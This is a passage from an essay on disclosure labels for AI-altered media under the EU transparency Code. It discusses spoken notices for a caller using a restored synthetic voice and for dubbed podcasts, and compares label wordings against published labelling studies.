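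The dubbed creator's reel fits the "partly modified" label, since a person filmed it and software then changed the voice and perhaps the mouth. The executive avatar is harder to classify, because the "fully AI-generated" icon is for content with no human-created elements beyond the prompt and so would not suit a video scripted by staff. A publisher could avoid the problem by using the basic icon with a few words of explanation. The Commission gives the example of a deep fake video with the text "voices generated with", followed by the icon.

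Someone holding a phone to their ear cannot see an icon. The European Commission was still seeking suggestions on how an icon could work in sound alone when it published the first draft of the Code, *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025). The final Code uses a spoken disclaimer instead, and publishers choose the wording. The published results of the icon tests do not cover spoken notices.

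### A phone call in a restored voice

Suppose a woman who can no longer speak calls a supplier for work, typing her words while software says them in her old voice. If the call opens with "This call uses an AI-generated voice", the supplier may well think it is a robocall and hang up. A supplier who stays on the line may also think that no human is choosing the words, if people interpret AI labels on calls as they do on headlines.

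She could open instead with "I'm typing, and a computer is speaking for me in my own voice." This takes about five seconds at an ordinary speaking rate. The supplier learns that the voice is synthetic and that a person is on the line, and can expect pauses while she types. She can save the sentence and play it with one key. She still gives up some privacy, because the sentence implies that she has difficulty speaking, but it does not name an illness.

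The notice should be in the restored voice, because a stock voice would bring back the robotic sound that stigmatises patients and would suggest an automated system. The caller would have to repeat the notice whenever the supplier transferred her to a colleague. Somebody who makes many calls a day would find this tiresome, which is a good reason not to require the notice when the listener already knows the caller.

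Researchers could test this cheaply by randomly assigning consenting businesses to receive calls with no notice, the "AI-generated" notice or the fuller sentence. They could count how many people hang up, how many carry out the request, and how many understand that a person chose the words. The first two counts would measure how much the notice hinders the caller, and only the third would measure whether it informed anyone.

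### A dubbed podcast

If a Spanish interview programme publishes an English version with clones of the host's and guest's voices, a suitable opening would be "This interview took place in Spanish. Software translated it and copied the speakers' voices," which takes about six seconds to say. A different voice should read this notice, because listeners could mistake one in the host's cloned voice for part of the programme, or take the clone for the host's real English.

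Many listeners will miss a spoken notice at the start of a podcast episode, because podcast apps have buttons that skip 15 or 30 seconds and people often resume halfway through. Repeating a six-second notice every ten minutes of an hour-long episode would take 36 seconds, or 1 per cent of the running time. The app can also show the notice as text beside the episode title, which would reach people who skipped the opening. Neither method helps when somebody posts a clip elsewhere, so publishers who make their own clips should add the notice to each one.

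Unlike a bare label, a podcast notice can tell listeners where to find the original. If a guest appears to say something outrageous, a listener who knows that software translated the sentence can check the Spanish original before blaming the guest.

### What the dubbed creator's label could say

The label wordings below differ mainly in whether viewers can tell from them that a real person made the video and that the voice is a copy.

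| Wording | What viewers can infer | What they may miss or get wrong | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" | A model made the content | They may think a model chose the message too | Tested on headlines by Altay and Gilardi, and on images by Wittenberg and colleagues and Pawelczyk and colleagues |
| "Manipulated" | Somebody altered the content | They may suspect deceit | Tested on misleading images by Wittenberg and colleagues |
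| "Auto-dubbed" | Software replaced the original speech | Whether the voice is a clone | Not in these experiments |
| "Translated with Meta AI" | The original was in another language | That the voice is synthetic, or that the mouth has changed | Not in these experiments |
| "Voices generated with AI" | The voices are synthetic and the rest may be real | That the words are a translation | The Commission's example, with no published score |
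| "Translated with AI in the speaker's own voice" | The message is the speaker's and the translation is a machine's | They may think the speaker recorded the translation | Not in these experiments |

The label "Translated with AI in the speaker's own voice" credits the creator with the message, but viewers could take "own voice" to mean that the creator read a machine translation aloud. "Translated by AI and spoken in a synthetic copy of the speaker's voice" removes the ambiguity, and a platform could add "lips adjusted to match" when it has re-rendered the mouth. None of these labels shows that the creator agreed to the dub, although "own voice" might lead viewers to assume so.

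The longer wording is closest to the definitions that removed the penalty in Altay and Gilardi's second study, so it is the most promising for honest creators. People may not read a label that long, so a platform could put "Translated by AI, synthetic voice" on the video and the full sentence one tap away.

Meta and YouTube could test label wordings by showing different versions to randomly chosen viewers of the same dub. They could then ask a sample of those viewers whether the speaker had said these words in this language, and whether they believed the advice. A good label would change the answers to the first question but not the second. The platforms could also count how many people switched to the original. Regulators could use the comparison only if the platforms published the results, including any showing that an honest label reduced a creator's audience.
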